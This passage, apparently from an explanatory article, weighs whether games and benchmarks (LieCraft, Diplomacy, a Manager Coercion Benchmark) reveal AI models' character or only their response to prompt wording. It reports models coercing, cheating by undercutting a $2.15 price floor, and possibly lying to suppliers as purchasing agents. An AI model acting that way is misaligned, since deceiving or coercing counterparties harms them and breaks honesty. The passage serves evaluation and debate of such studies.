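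Critics reply that games mostly measure how models role-play and respond to the wording of prompts. This explains other findings better, such as why Gemma3-27B's choices in LieCraft depended on the story, or why Gemini 2.5 Flash's records in LieCraft and Diplomacy differed. Instructions can also restrain models. According to TechRepublic, telling models not to coerce anyone reduced the worst behaviour of every model in a test called the Manager Coercion Benchmark.

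The undercutting of the $2.15 price floor does not help decide between these explanations. A model with a tendency to cheat would have cut its price, and so would one simply following an instruction to maximise its bank balance. People in the same position might well have done the same.

The results can still matter in practice even if the critics are right. A company that puts an agent in charge of purchasing also gives it a role and a goal, and the goal may well be to save as much money as possible. If a model lies to suppliers because of such a prompt, it may do so for any company that uses a similar one. The critics' argument is stronger against claims about a model's general character, such as that Claude is peaceful or o3 is a schemer, than against a narrow prediction about the same model with similar instructions, penalties and chances of getting caught.
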